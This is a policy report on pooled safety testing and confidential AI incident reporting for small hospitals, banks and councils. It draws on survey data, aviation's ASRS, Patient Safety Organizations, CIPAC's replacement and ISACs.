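# Pooled safety research and incident sharing among smaller AI deployers

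## Who are the smaller AI deployers, and what do they lack?

Through pooled safety research and incident sharing, organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) work together to learn how their systems fail and how to prevent it. Such arrangements are new for AI but have existed for decades for other hazards. Hospitals report medical errors to outside bodies that study them, and banks warn one another of cyberattacks. Small organisations might gain most from doing the same for AI. They buy AI systems from other companies, and most employ nobody who could test a system or work out why it failed. Large AI laboratories have whole teams for that. Whether a jointly owned body could give a small hospital, bank or council something comparable depends first on what such organisations have now.

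A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a developer is the company that built the model or product. Three hypothetical examples show the range of smaller deployers. An independent rural hospital with twenty beds uses electronic health record (EHR) software, which holds patients' charts and came with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its doctors also use a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. A community bank with four branches and $400 million in assets uses a vendor's model to flag suspicious payments. A town council with one IT employee has a website chatbot that answers questions about refuse collection and benefits.

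An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes or contributes to harm. The hospital has an incident if its sepsis model gives no alert, the nurses rely on it, and a patient gets antibiotics six hours late. The bank has one if its model wrongly blocks a family's rent payment and the family is charged a penalty. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone caught it or by chance. For example, the note-taking tool records ten times the right dose and the doctor corrects it before signing, or the council's chatbot gives the wrong deadline for a claim and a clerk notices before any resident does.

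In a sector consortium, organisations in one line of work jointly pay for and govern shared services. For example, sixty rural hospitals might each pay a yearly fee for a common team of testers and a common desk for incident reports. The comparison here is with the safety staff of a frontier laboratory, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Those staff try to make a new model misbehave before release, measure whether it has dangerous abilities, watch for malfunction and misuse once people are using it, and investigate what went wrong. They also research why models misbehave and how to train them differently, with more access to the model than any deployer has.

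### How many hospitals test what they buy

Hospitals supply the best data on the gap, because the American Hospital Association asks about AI in a yearly survey of hospital information technology. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers from 2023 in a paper in *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), the university's account of the paper, reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias.

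These tests are part of local validation, which means testing a system on the deployer's own data and in its own workflow. For the sepsis model, an analyst would take last year's charts and compare the model's alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. The analyst would then calculate the sensitivity, which is the share of septic patients the model flagged, and the specificity, which is the share of other patients it correctly did not flag. A bias test repeats the calculation for separate groups of patients. The developer's own results cannot establish how well the model works at a rural hospital, because the hospital's patients may be quite unlike those the developer used to build it. Nong made this point about hospitals with few resources, which buy their models "off the shelf".

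Those hospitals also tested least. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that local testing was more common among hospitals with high operating margins, members of hospital systems (groups under common ownership or management) and hospitals that had developed models themselves. The researchers explained the last pattern by saying that building and testing a model take much the same expertise. Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists their reasons why a hospital might not test: cost, lack of technical capacity, underestimation of the harm, no financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. A consortium could plausibly help with cost and capacity, but it would do much less for a hospital that sees no reason to test.

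Federal figures for the following year show how far the independent hospitals have fallen behind. ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, compared the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the same survey in a data brief of September 2025. Adoption of predictive AI rose from 66% to 71% of hospitals overall. The averages conceal a split between independent hospitals and members of systems:

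| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | System member, 2023 | System member, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 31% | 37% | 81% | 86% |
| Users that test most or all models for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Users that test most or all models for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Users that monitor most or all models after installation | not asked | 38% | not asked | 62% |

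Independent hospitals had the lowest testing rates of any group in the brief, below rural hospitals and critical access hospitals, a federal category for very small and remote hospitals. In one year, the gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and those in hospital systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35. Ten of those 13 extra points came from increased testing at system hospitals. The other three came from a drop among independents, which may be noise because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI.

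The *Health Affairs* percentages very probably describe hospitals that test their models routinely, and many of the hospitals they leave out still test some models. In 2023, 63% of hospitals using models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 44% had done so for bias, which is close to the *Health Affairs* results. The shares that had tested at least a few models were higher, at 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. All of these figures are self-reported, and only about half of hospitals responded. In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias.

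The table gives some support to pooling, because a hospital system is already a kind of pool in which one team of analysts can serve every member. It cannot establish that pooling works, because system hospitals may also differ from independents in size and money. A system's head office can also order a member to test, which a consortium of equals cannot easily do.

Adoption has since risen above these figures. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed in 2025 and found that 81% used AI of some kind. It found that 77% used generative AI, which produces text or images, mostly to draft notes from recorded consultations. The previous year's survey counted only generative AI built into the EHR, so the overall figures are hard to compare, but on that narrower measure the share roughly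 doubled, from about 32% to 61%. After adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics, critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use predictive AI, but there was no significant difference for generative AI.

Its ability to check that tool probably has not kept pace. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports whether hospitals in the 2024 data tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after installation. About a third of the hospitals that used predictive models did none of the three, yet more than a quarter of that third had already put generative AI into their records systems.

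In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book Research, summarised by Advisory Board (2025), large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their 2026 budgets for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% for small hospitals. Since small hospitals also have smaller budgets, the difference in dollars must be much larger than those percentages suggest. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said that vendors' claims about AI were difficult to verify without formal governance.

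### Banks and councils

Nothing as detailed exists for small banks. In the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or using it in a limited way for specific functions. Of the 268 banks in the previous year's survey (CSBS, 2025), 69% had between $100 million and $1 billion in assets and nearly half had one to five branches, so the invented bank with four branches would be ordinary among them. The bankers in that survey thought AI was promising but complained about the cost of putting it in place. The share that had received and seriously considered an offer to buy the bank had doubled in a year, to 12%, and the main reason they gave was that they could not achieve economies of scale. None of these figures show how many small banks test their models.

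The shortage of people is better documented for local governments. *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (Jordan, 2026), a National League of Cities article, reports that only 10% of US cities have assigned staff to AI and 9% of local governments have a formal policy for using it internally. Even computer security, a much older need, is thinly staffed. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees. It also quotes a manager at the Center, a non-profit that serves local governments, who said that a city or county office may have a single IT or security person for everything.

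The closest figures to the hospitals' testing data come from English councils. In the Local Government Association's survey *State of the sector* (2025), 95% of responding councils were using or exploring AI, and 68% of those were paying outside suppliers for it or about to. Of the councils that had bought AI or were buying it, 58% called knowing how to evaluate a product a moderate or great barrier. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against applying the results to the rest.

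A consortium that provides expertise for a membership fee would be easier to sell to deployers that mainly lack expertise than to those that mainly lack money. American respondents cited expertise more often. ICMA, the association of city and county managers, reports that 63% of municipal respondents named limited internal expertise or staffing as the biggest barrier, and 41% cited funding. In a survey of local government employees described by Tech Policy Press, 50% cited expertise and 38% cited funding. The English councils cited funding more often, with 62% naming lack of funding as a barrier, 56% lack of staff capabilities and 52% lack of staff capacity.

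Some councils become AI deployers without quite deciding to. For *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) interviewed 35 people from 22 organisations and reviewed 101 UK case studies. Specialist staff were few, unevenly spread between councils and increasingly stretched, while vendors were adding AI to products that councils already had. For *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, a large share of them from rural towns and villages, and concluded that many of these governments already use consumer AI tools. A council that starts using AI in these ways may not have listed its AI systems, let alone tested them.

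### What members could pool

Smaller deployers can share knowledge of failures, the work of testing, and research. Sharing is useful because so many of them run the same product. In the 2024 survey that Everson and colleagues analysed, three companies (Epic, Oracle and Meditech) supplied the records systems of 88% of US hospitals, and ONC found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI ran models from their records vendor. The sepsis model in the twenty-bed hospital is therefore probably used in many others, and a fault that one hospital finds is likely to matter to the rest. But hospitals don't always run identical tools. About half of those using AI in 2025 reported tools they had developed themselves, which Richwine and colleagues take to be mostly commercial models that a hospital has adapted with its own instructions.

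Knowledge of failures is the easiest thing to share, since a warning takes almost no effort to copy, but the hardest for a small organisation to gather alone. Suppose the note-taking tool drops a drug allergy from one note in 20,000, and the hospital produces 1,000 notes a month. The fault would occur there about once in twenty months, and staff would probably take it for someone's mistake. Across sixty such hospitals, it would occur three times a month, and if staff noticed and reported it, a pattern would appear within weeks.

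Hospitals that test together save money on the work that is the same for all of them: deciding what to measure, writing the test cases and software, and interpreting the results, which takes some knowledge of statistics. If this shared work costs *F* and running the finished test on one hospital's records costs *L*, then *n* hospitals spend *n*(*F* + *L*) working separately and *F* + *nL* working together. When *F* is large, as it is if the work requires hiring a specialist, a consortium removes most of each member's expense. It saves them little if most of the labour is extracting and cleaning local records.

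Pooling also gives small deployers enough cases to evaluate a model, which money alone would not. If twenty of the hospital's patients had sepsis last year and the model flagged sixteen, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. That interval is too wide to distinguish a good model from a poor one, and splitting the twenty patients by sex or ethnicity would leave too few in each group to detect bias. Sixty hospitals with the same results would together have 1,200 cases and an interval of roughly 78% to 82%. The pooled figure is an average, so each hospital would still need some check of its own.

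Research covers what nobody yet knows, including how to test some AI tools. Sepsis models have standard measures, but tools that write clinical notes do not. Everson and colleagues describe the science of ensuring that generative AI is fair, valid and safe as "still emerging". The council has the same difficulty with its chatbot. Fenning found little robust quantitative evidence of what AI does for local government, and recommended funding for high-quality evaluation, along with shared expertise and reusable solutions, so that councils are not each "reinventing the wheel". No single town could justify the price of a proper study of chatbot errors, which would need hundreds of sample questions and trained people to mark the answers. If such a study cost $400,000, two hundred towns could split it for $2,000 each.

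## What happens to a confidential incident report, and what protects the reporter?

People who notice a fault in an AI tool often have reasons to keep quiet, so other deployers may never be warned. Aviation and medicine have spent decades learning how to turn individual reports into useful warnings while protecting the people who make them. AI has no comparable system in wide use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how regulators and researchers handle AI incidents and found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

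### One report from start to finish

Suppose a hospital with 25 beds belongs to a consortium of sixty members that runs a shared desk for incident reports. Fourteen minutes into a consultation, a patient mentions that penicillin once made her throat swell. The hospital's AI note-taking tool leaves this out of its draft, and the doctor signs the note. Two days later, a colleague relies on the note and orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The pharmacist finds the allergy in an older record and stops the order, so this is a near miss.

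The pharmacist first fills in the hospital's ordinary safety form and ticks a box to show that AI may have been involved. Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has designed its reporting this way. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper from Duke's health-policy institute and its AI governance programme, explains that the flag helps identify AI events faster without giving front-line staff a second system to learn. When a report is flagged at Duke, a clinician who knows AI and a monitor from the governance team join the people responsible for the tool in looking for the cause. A 25-bed hospital has no such specialists, so its safety officer forwards the form to the consortium, whose analysts take the specialists' place in the investigation.

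An analyst triages the form the same day, judging its urgency by how badly a patient could be hurt if nobody caught the error and by how many members use the same tool. The analyst can know how many only if each hospital has told the desk which tools it uses. Joyce and colleagues recommend that every health system keep a searchable inventory of its AI tools, and the consortium could build its list from those inventories. A missed allergy can kill, and 24 members use this tool, so the report goes to the front of the queue.

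The analyst then phones the pharmacist and the doctor to ask whether the patient said "penicillin" aloud, whether the transcript contains it, and whether the vendor had recently updated the software. The allergy is in the transcript, so the tool transcribed it correctly but left it out of the summary. The analyst has to call quickly because the vendor may delete recordings after a few weeks. Sidhu and colleagues note that deployers such as the hospital can't always monitor the full text that a model was working from, so the desk may have to ask the vendor for it.

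Next, the analyst de-identifies the report by removing details that would reveal who reported the event or whom it concerned. The analyst deletes the names of the patient, the staff and the hospital, and then destroys the pharmacist's contact details. The desk can't ask the pharmacist anything after that, so the phone call comes first. The hospital keeps a case number it can quote if it learns something new.

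A search of earlier reports turns up two that look similar. In June another member's tool left a blood thinner out of a note, and in September a third hospital's tool left out a latex allergy. All three consultations were long, and all three hospitals had installed the same update. The analyst suspects the new version cuts too much when it shortens a long conversation.

The desk sends members a short alert that names the product and describes the suspected fault, with a note that the alert is based on only three reports. It also tells doctors to check allergies and medicines against the patient's list before signing. The desk sends the technical details to the vendor separately.

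A month later, the vendor announces a fix. The desk keeps the case open and writes twenty scripted consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy late, and two hospitals play them to both versions of the tool. The old version drops the allergy in six of the twenty and the new one in none. This is encouraging, but a tool with a true failure rate as high as 14% would still pass all twenty about one time in twenty. A few hundred scripts would give a much firmer answer, and writing that many is practical because the desk does it once for everybody.

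### What the form should ask

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compared it with a European Commission template and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Commission's template focuses on identifying the exact product, down to its software version. The OECD framework puts more weight on how people were using the system, how much it did on its own, and whether several systems were interacting. The OECD also asks whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and lists possibilities such as overreliance, deliberate misuse and human error.

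A consortium needs both kinds of information. Without the version, the analyst could not have connected the three reports, and without the circumstances there would have been no clue that long consultations mattered. For the invented case, the essential fields would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Note-taking tool, version 4.2, installed in March | Finds other members at risk |
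| Settings | Emergency-visit template, short notes | Shows whether a local choice contributed |
| Task | Draft a note from a recorded consultation | Separates normal use from improvised use |
| What staff saw | Allergy in the transcript but not in the draft | Locates the fault |
| Harm | None; wrong drug ordered but not given | Sets the urgency |
| Detection | Pharmacist, from an older record, two days later | Shows which safeguards worked |

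A busy pharmacist will not answer 29 questions. Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report should cover only what the reporter can reasonably know, and that reporters should mark answers as known, estimated or unknown. Details can follow in later reports under the same case number. A confidential desk would need to change their template before using it, because it requires the reporter's name and has a question about when someone detected the fault but no separate question about how.

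The OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both cover events that led to harm, so the missed allergy would fall outside both. A desk that adopted the OECD's definition along with its fields would lose reports of near misses, which are the easiest to learn from because nobody has been hurt and there is less to hide.

Reports about note-taking tools would probably be plentiful if staff noticed every error. Raj Ratwani directs a research centre at MedStar Health on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. In remarks quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Ratwani called the number of errors and potential safety issues with new AI technologies "staggering". MedStar's evaluations of note-taking tools found several errors in each consultation. Some were omissions of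 critical information from the conversation, and others were additions of material that did not belong in the draft. Ratwani did not break the errors down by severity, and many may be harmless. A desk that invited hospitals to report every error would get more reports than it could handle, so it would need a threshold, such as any error that could have changed treatment.

Staff do not notice every error, though. Ratwani also described a simulation in which doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the doctors missed it. MedStar lets staff flag AI in a safety report, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because people who see a problem often blame something else. A pharmacist who concluded that the doctor had forgotten to write down the allergy would file a report about the doctor. Joyce and colleagues add that patients, who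 are often the first to notice harm, usually don't know that AI was involved.

### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

The best-known confidential reporting system grew out of a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel to warn TWA's pilots.

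The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US pilots, invited reports the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could ground them, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, the space agency, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. The FAA pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it.

Two rules protect the reporter. Under the first, the FAA may not use a report to NASA in an enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The second offers limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence provided that four conditions hold:

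- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

The paper form carries the pilot's name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy, and the pilot can use it later to prove they filed a report. Before adding an account to the public database, the analysts remove names and make details such as the airline and the exact time less specific. Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes, which pilots can know before they report. The analysts forward those accounts to the authorities with the names included.

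ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1976, including about 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA states that it has never exposed a reporter's identity. ASRS analysts send alerts to the FAA, airports and manufacturers, publish a monthly newsletter, and run database searches for investigators and researchers. Alerts have led to corrected charts, clearer runway markings and changes to equipment.

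It is harder to establish whether ASRS has reduced accidents. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, warning systems and training also improved, and there is no comparable national industry without reporting to serve as a control. The high volume of reports is better evidence for the narrower claim that people will describe their own mistakes if a trusted outsider collects the reports and they gain something from reporting.

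AI deployers could copy the independent operator fairly easily, but the immunity would be harder to copy. It works for pilots only because a single agency can penalize them and can agree not to. A hospital that reports a faulty note-taking tool worries about patients' lawyers, state inspectors and its vendor, and none of them can waive the others' claims.

### How Patient Safety Organizations protect hospitals

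In American health care, by contrast, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs). Hospitals and other providers can report safety events to them, and the law protects the confidentiality of those reports. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the federal health department, keeps the official list of PSOs. ECRI, a non-profit that also takes reports about AI, runs one of the best-known PSOs.

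The Act protects a category of information called patient safety work product. The material a hospital assembles for its PSO through an internal process for collecting safety information becomes privileged. With narrow exceptions, a patient's lawyer cannot obtain it or use it in court, regulators cannot demand it, and journalists cannot get it through freedom-of-information laws. The health department can fine anyone who discloses it improperly. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

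The privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. In the invented case, the pharmacist's account and the analyst's notes would be protected if the consortium's desk were a PSO or worked through one. The patient's chart would not be, and the AI's draft and the recording probably would not be either, since the hospital created them in the course of care. A hospital also cannot use a PSO to avoid duties it already has, so the privilege does not cover a report that state law requires it to file or a record it must keep. The Florida Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 2017 when it ruled that patients could see incident reports that hospitals had placed with a PSO, because Florida law required the hospitals to create them.

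A PSO may share identifiable reports with a manufacturer if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product, but Joyce and colleagues point out that many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority. Before sharing reports about those tools with the vendor, the PSO would have to remove everything that identifies the hospital or get the hospital's permission. A consortium could ask for that permission in its membership agreement, so analysts would not have to seek it while a dangerous fault was spreading.

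The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals about PSOs for a 2019 report, fourteen years after the Act. About 59% of general acute-care hospitals were working with one. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent later safety events. These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, and the inspectors did not measure injuries. Even so, the result is encouraging, because the usual complaint about reporting systems is that reporters get no feedback. Hospitals that did not take part often thought a PSO would duplicate what they already did. Uncertainty about the legal protection was another obstacle.

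National data took far longer to appear. Congress wanted PSOs to feed a network of databases so that analysts could find patterns no single PSO would see, but the network did not publish its first data until June 2019. PSOs had to submit reports in standard federal formats, and many hospitals collected theirs in other formats that were laborious to convert. An AI consortium would have the same problem if it let each member design its own form and tried to merge the results afterwards.

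### Why small sectors are hard to disguise

Removing names protects a pilot because several hundred thousand others could have written the same report. It gives much less protection in a group of sixty hospitals. In the invented case, 24 of them use the note-taking tool, perhaps six have installed version 4.2, and only one of those six has 25 beds and an emergency department. A reader who knew these four facts could identify the hospital. In a small town, neighbours may also have heard about the patient.

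An analyst can make the details of a report less specific, but the details that identify the hospital are often the ones that make the warning useful. An alert that said only "A member had trouble with an AI tool" would protect everyone involved but be too vague to use. The desk could keep the full record private and publish only the product, the version and the fault, leaving out the hospital's size and state. It could also wait until three hospitals had reported the same fault. Waiting is reasonable for a minor fault but dangerous for one like a missed allergy, so the consortium should decide beforehand which faults justify an immediate alert.

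These measures hide little from the vendor, which has its own logs and may remember who called its support line. If members fear that a vendor will retaliate by raising prices or withdrawing help, they need a contract that forbids it. Consortia can also make reporters harder to identify by merging, since a desk that served hospitals in several states, or both banks and credit unions, would have more possible sources for each report.

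### Why the number of reports is not an incident rate

A desk that receives forty reports about one tool and ten about another can't conclude that the first is worse. The expected number of reports, *R*, depends on four things:

*R* = *N* × *f* × *d* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of times people use the tool, *f* is the share of uses in which it fails, *d* is the share of failures that someone notices, and *r* is the share of noticed failures that someone reports. The failure rate is *f* alone. If forty hospitals use the first tool and four use the second, the second produced more reports per hospital, but even that comparison assumes that staff in both groups are equally watchful.

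The last two terms matter a great deal. In the earlier example, a note-taking tool dropped an allergy about three times a month across sixty hospitals. If doctors miss 75% of these failures, as they did with errors in the simulated messages, and staff report half of the rest, the desk receives a report roughly every eleven weeks. Collecting the three reports in the invented case would take about eight months. The desk would see the pattern within weeks only if staff noticed far more of the failures.

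Report counts also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A training session on AI errors will raise *d* and *r*, and the consortium may then see twice as many reports about a tool that hasn't changed. Duke Health's dashboards show normalised counts of AI issues and safety events. Normalising can correct for differences in use but cannot recover failures that nobody reported. NASA warns users of the ASRS database against inferring how common a problem is. The number of reports does set a minimum, because at least that many people described such an event. To estimate the true rate of missed allergies, the consortium would have to check a random sample of notes against their recordings.

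### What a reporter risks

Lawsuits are the risk that hospitals know best. Outside the PSO system, a report that a tool drops allergies could help a later patient prove that the hospital knew of the danger and kept using the tool. Contracts make this worse, because vendors of electronic health records typically include clauses that protect themselves and leave the hospital liable, according to Ratwani, who sees the same pattern emerging for AI. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider safe harbours (legal provisions that shield specified conduct from liability) for organisations that share information about AI safety.

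No equivalent of the 2005 Act covers AI incidents at banks, councils or schools. If these organisations have their own lawyers investigate a failure, the findings may be privileged, but sharing them with other organisations will usually forfeit that privilege. A bank's regulators can also read its internal records, and may treat an honest report as evidence of poor control over its models. No banking agency has offered a deal like the FAA's for reports about AI.

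Public bodies also have to consider records requests. If the town council reports that its chatbot gave residents the wrong deadline for a benefit, a journalist may be able to obtain the report. England's Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for information received in confidence from someone else, which could cover a warning from a neighbour but would not cover the council's account of its own mistake. A participating council would be wise to write each report as though residents might read it.

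Privacy law limits what anyone can put in a report. US hospitals may send patients' details to a PSO under a suitable contract, because federal health-privacy rules treat patient-safety work as part of a hospital's normal operations. The usual way to prepare a report for wider circulation is to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state. Banks cannot legally reveal that they have filed a suspicious-activity report with the government, so a bank describing how its payment model failed must not disclose whether the flagged payment led to one.

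Vendors' confidentiality clauses also deter reporting, since a small deployer may not know whether it is allowed to discuss a product's faults. Hospitals have some protection because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 restricts gag clauses by developers of federally certified health software, and the rule that implements it specifically protects reports to PSOs about hazards. But a separate note-taking tool may not be certified, and the Act doesn't cover a council's chatbot. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to choose vendors that will be open about known safety problems, disclose changes and investigate reports jointly. Sixty hospitals negotiating a standard clause together could probably get more of these commitments than one hospital could.

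### The end of CIPAC and the dispute over its successor

A consortium may also want to discuss AI failures with the government. For nearly two decades, US hospitals, banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure discussed security threats with the government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and publish their papers. The Department of Homeland Security exempted CIPAC from that law in the council's founding notice, *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006). It reasoned that disclosure could show attackers where to strike, and that having to give fifteen days' notice before a closed meeting could prevent urgent meetings.

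The exemption ended when the Department of Homeland Security (2025) terminated its advisory committees, effective March 7, 2025. Two weeks later, in a letter published by GPA Midstream (2025), fifteen energy trade associations asked the government to preserve the exemption by some other means. The oil and gas sector then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD. Smart Cities Dive reported that industry representatives from several sectors said they too had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that people quickly stop sharing information when they lose a protection.

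The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on July 1, 2026. Accounts of its legal protections conflict. Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacked CIPAC's liability protections. Health-ISAC, the health sector's Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a member body that collects and circulates security information. Its *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* (2026) also criticized the loss of the shield, which it described as protection from antitrust and regulatory exposure. But FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

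The official documents favour FDD's account. The 2006 notice exempts CIPAC from the open-meetings law but gives no protection against lawsuits, regulators or antitrust claims. The Federal Register's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024) again mentions only that exemption, and the energy associations asked for nothing else. The department grants ANCHOR-CI the same exemption, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Industry therefore lost closed meetings with officials for almost sixteen months. Members may have felt safer from lawsuits and regulators under CIPAC because outsiders could not attend or read the minutes. But the exemption never protected records from freedom-of-information requests, as a former official of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency,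 explained in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*.

The change in who controls membership is clearer, since sectors used to choose their own representatives and CISA's director now has the final say. FDD thinks this could let the agency convene people faster, but warns that companies share more when they trust the selection process. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council, including cross-sector councils for threats that affect several industries. The former official suggested that one of these could cover AI threats. FDD cautions that extra councils could burden companies with few staff, so small deployers might struggle to attend.

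Neither body would protect the consortium's everyday work. Under the 2006 notice, meetings of private members alone did not count as CIPAC meetings, so CIPAC would not have covered sixty hospitals comparing AI failures among themselves. Their reports would depend on the PSO privilege for protection. For technical signs of a cyberattack, the hospitals could also rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A stopgap measure keeps that act's liability protections in place only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

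## Have information-sharing centres reduced harm?

American companies have shared warnings about cyberattacks since the late 1990s, a practice the 2015 Act protects. Pooled threat data can catch attacks that other defences miss, but despite this long record, nobody has established that organisations suffer fewer attacks because they joined a sharing body. A consortium for AI failures therefore can't cite cybersecurity as clear evidence that sharing reduces harm.

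President Clinton signed the directive that led to information-sharing centres in May 1998, after bombings in New York and Oklahoma City had raised fears for power, banking and other essential services. It encouraged industry to create a centre that would collect security information from companies, combine it with the government's and distribute the result. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) notes that the directive envisaged one centre for the whole private sector and cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. Industries instead set up their own Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and banks had the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) within a year. *The landscape of European ISACs in 2023* (Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska) counts 26 ISACs in the United States.

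Suppose an analyst at one bank finds that a fake invoice installs malicious software from a certain web address. The address is a threat indicator, a technical sign of an attack. The analyst sends it to the ISAC, which circulates it without naming the bank, and other members' firewalls can block it within minutes. Members also get mailing lists, working groups, meetings and written reports on attackers' methods. IT-ISAC's *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025), a review by the technology companies' centre, describes playbooks on more than 230 attackers and a tracker of ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

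A shared indicator prevents harm only if the same attackers target another member, the warning reaches that member before they do, the member's other defences would have missed the attack, and someone acts on the warning. Most of the research measures one of these conditions, and very little measures harm.

### Do members suffer fewer breaches?

Health-ISAC has made the boldest claim about outcomes. US health organisations must report any breach that exposes the records of 500 or more patients, and the government publishes a list of these breaches. Weiss (2020) reported in *Health-ISAC Members Prove To Be Resilient and Avoid the Wall of Shame* that the list held 2,673 breaches in May 2020 and that nearly 96% of the breached companies did not belong to Health-ISAC. Weiss, the centre's chief security officer, did not think this was a coincidence.

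The figure means little without knowing what share of the sector belonged. Call that share *s*. Members made up about 4% of the breached companies, so their breach rate relative to everyone else's was:

relative rate = (0.04 / *s*) ÷ (0.96 / (1 − *s*))

Weiss's comparison depends on the share of health organisations that were members, which Weiss did not give. If 10% were members, they appeared on the breach list at about 38% of the rate of non-members. If 4% were members, the rates were the same, and if only 1% were, members appeared about four times as often. The share may well have been small, because the reporting rule also covers dentists and small medical practices, few of which are likely to have joined. But if members were mostly large organisations with many records, they were also more likely to have breaches big enough to list. The comparison therefore can't establish whether members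 did better or worse than similar non-members.

The list also went back more than ten years, and Weiss compared it with the membership without saying when each member had belonged. A hospital that suffered a breach in 2012 and joined in 2019 could count as a breached member, though the ISAC had no chance to help it.

Even a correct comparison of rates could mislead, because members may already differ from non-members. A hospital that can afford a security team is more likely to pay for membership and less likely to suffer a breach, so members could have fewer breaches even if the ISAC never sent them anything. Weiss's article supports this reading, since it treats membership as further evidence that a company is investing in security.

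No published study appears to have separated the effect of joining an ISAC from existing differences between organisations that join and those that don't. Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed 16 practitioners and experts and concluded that the centres' effectiveness was "hard to assess". They also found no evidence that the 2015 Act had increased sharing, though they were writing soon after it passed. Yang, Kwon and Lee later found, in *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry* (2020), that the Act's effect on cybersecurity companies varied with company size, but they did not look at breaches.

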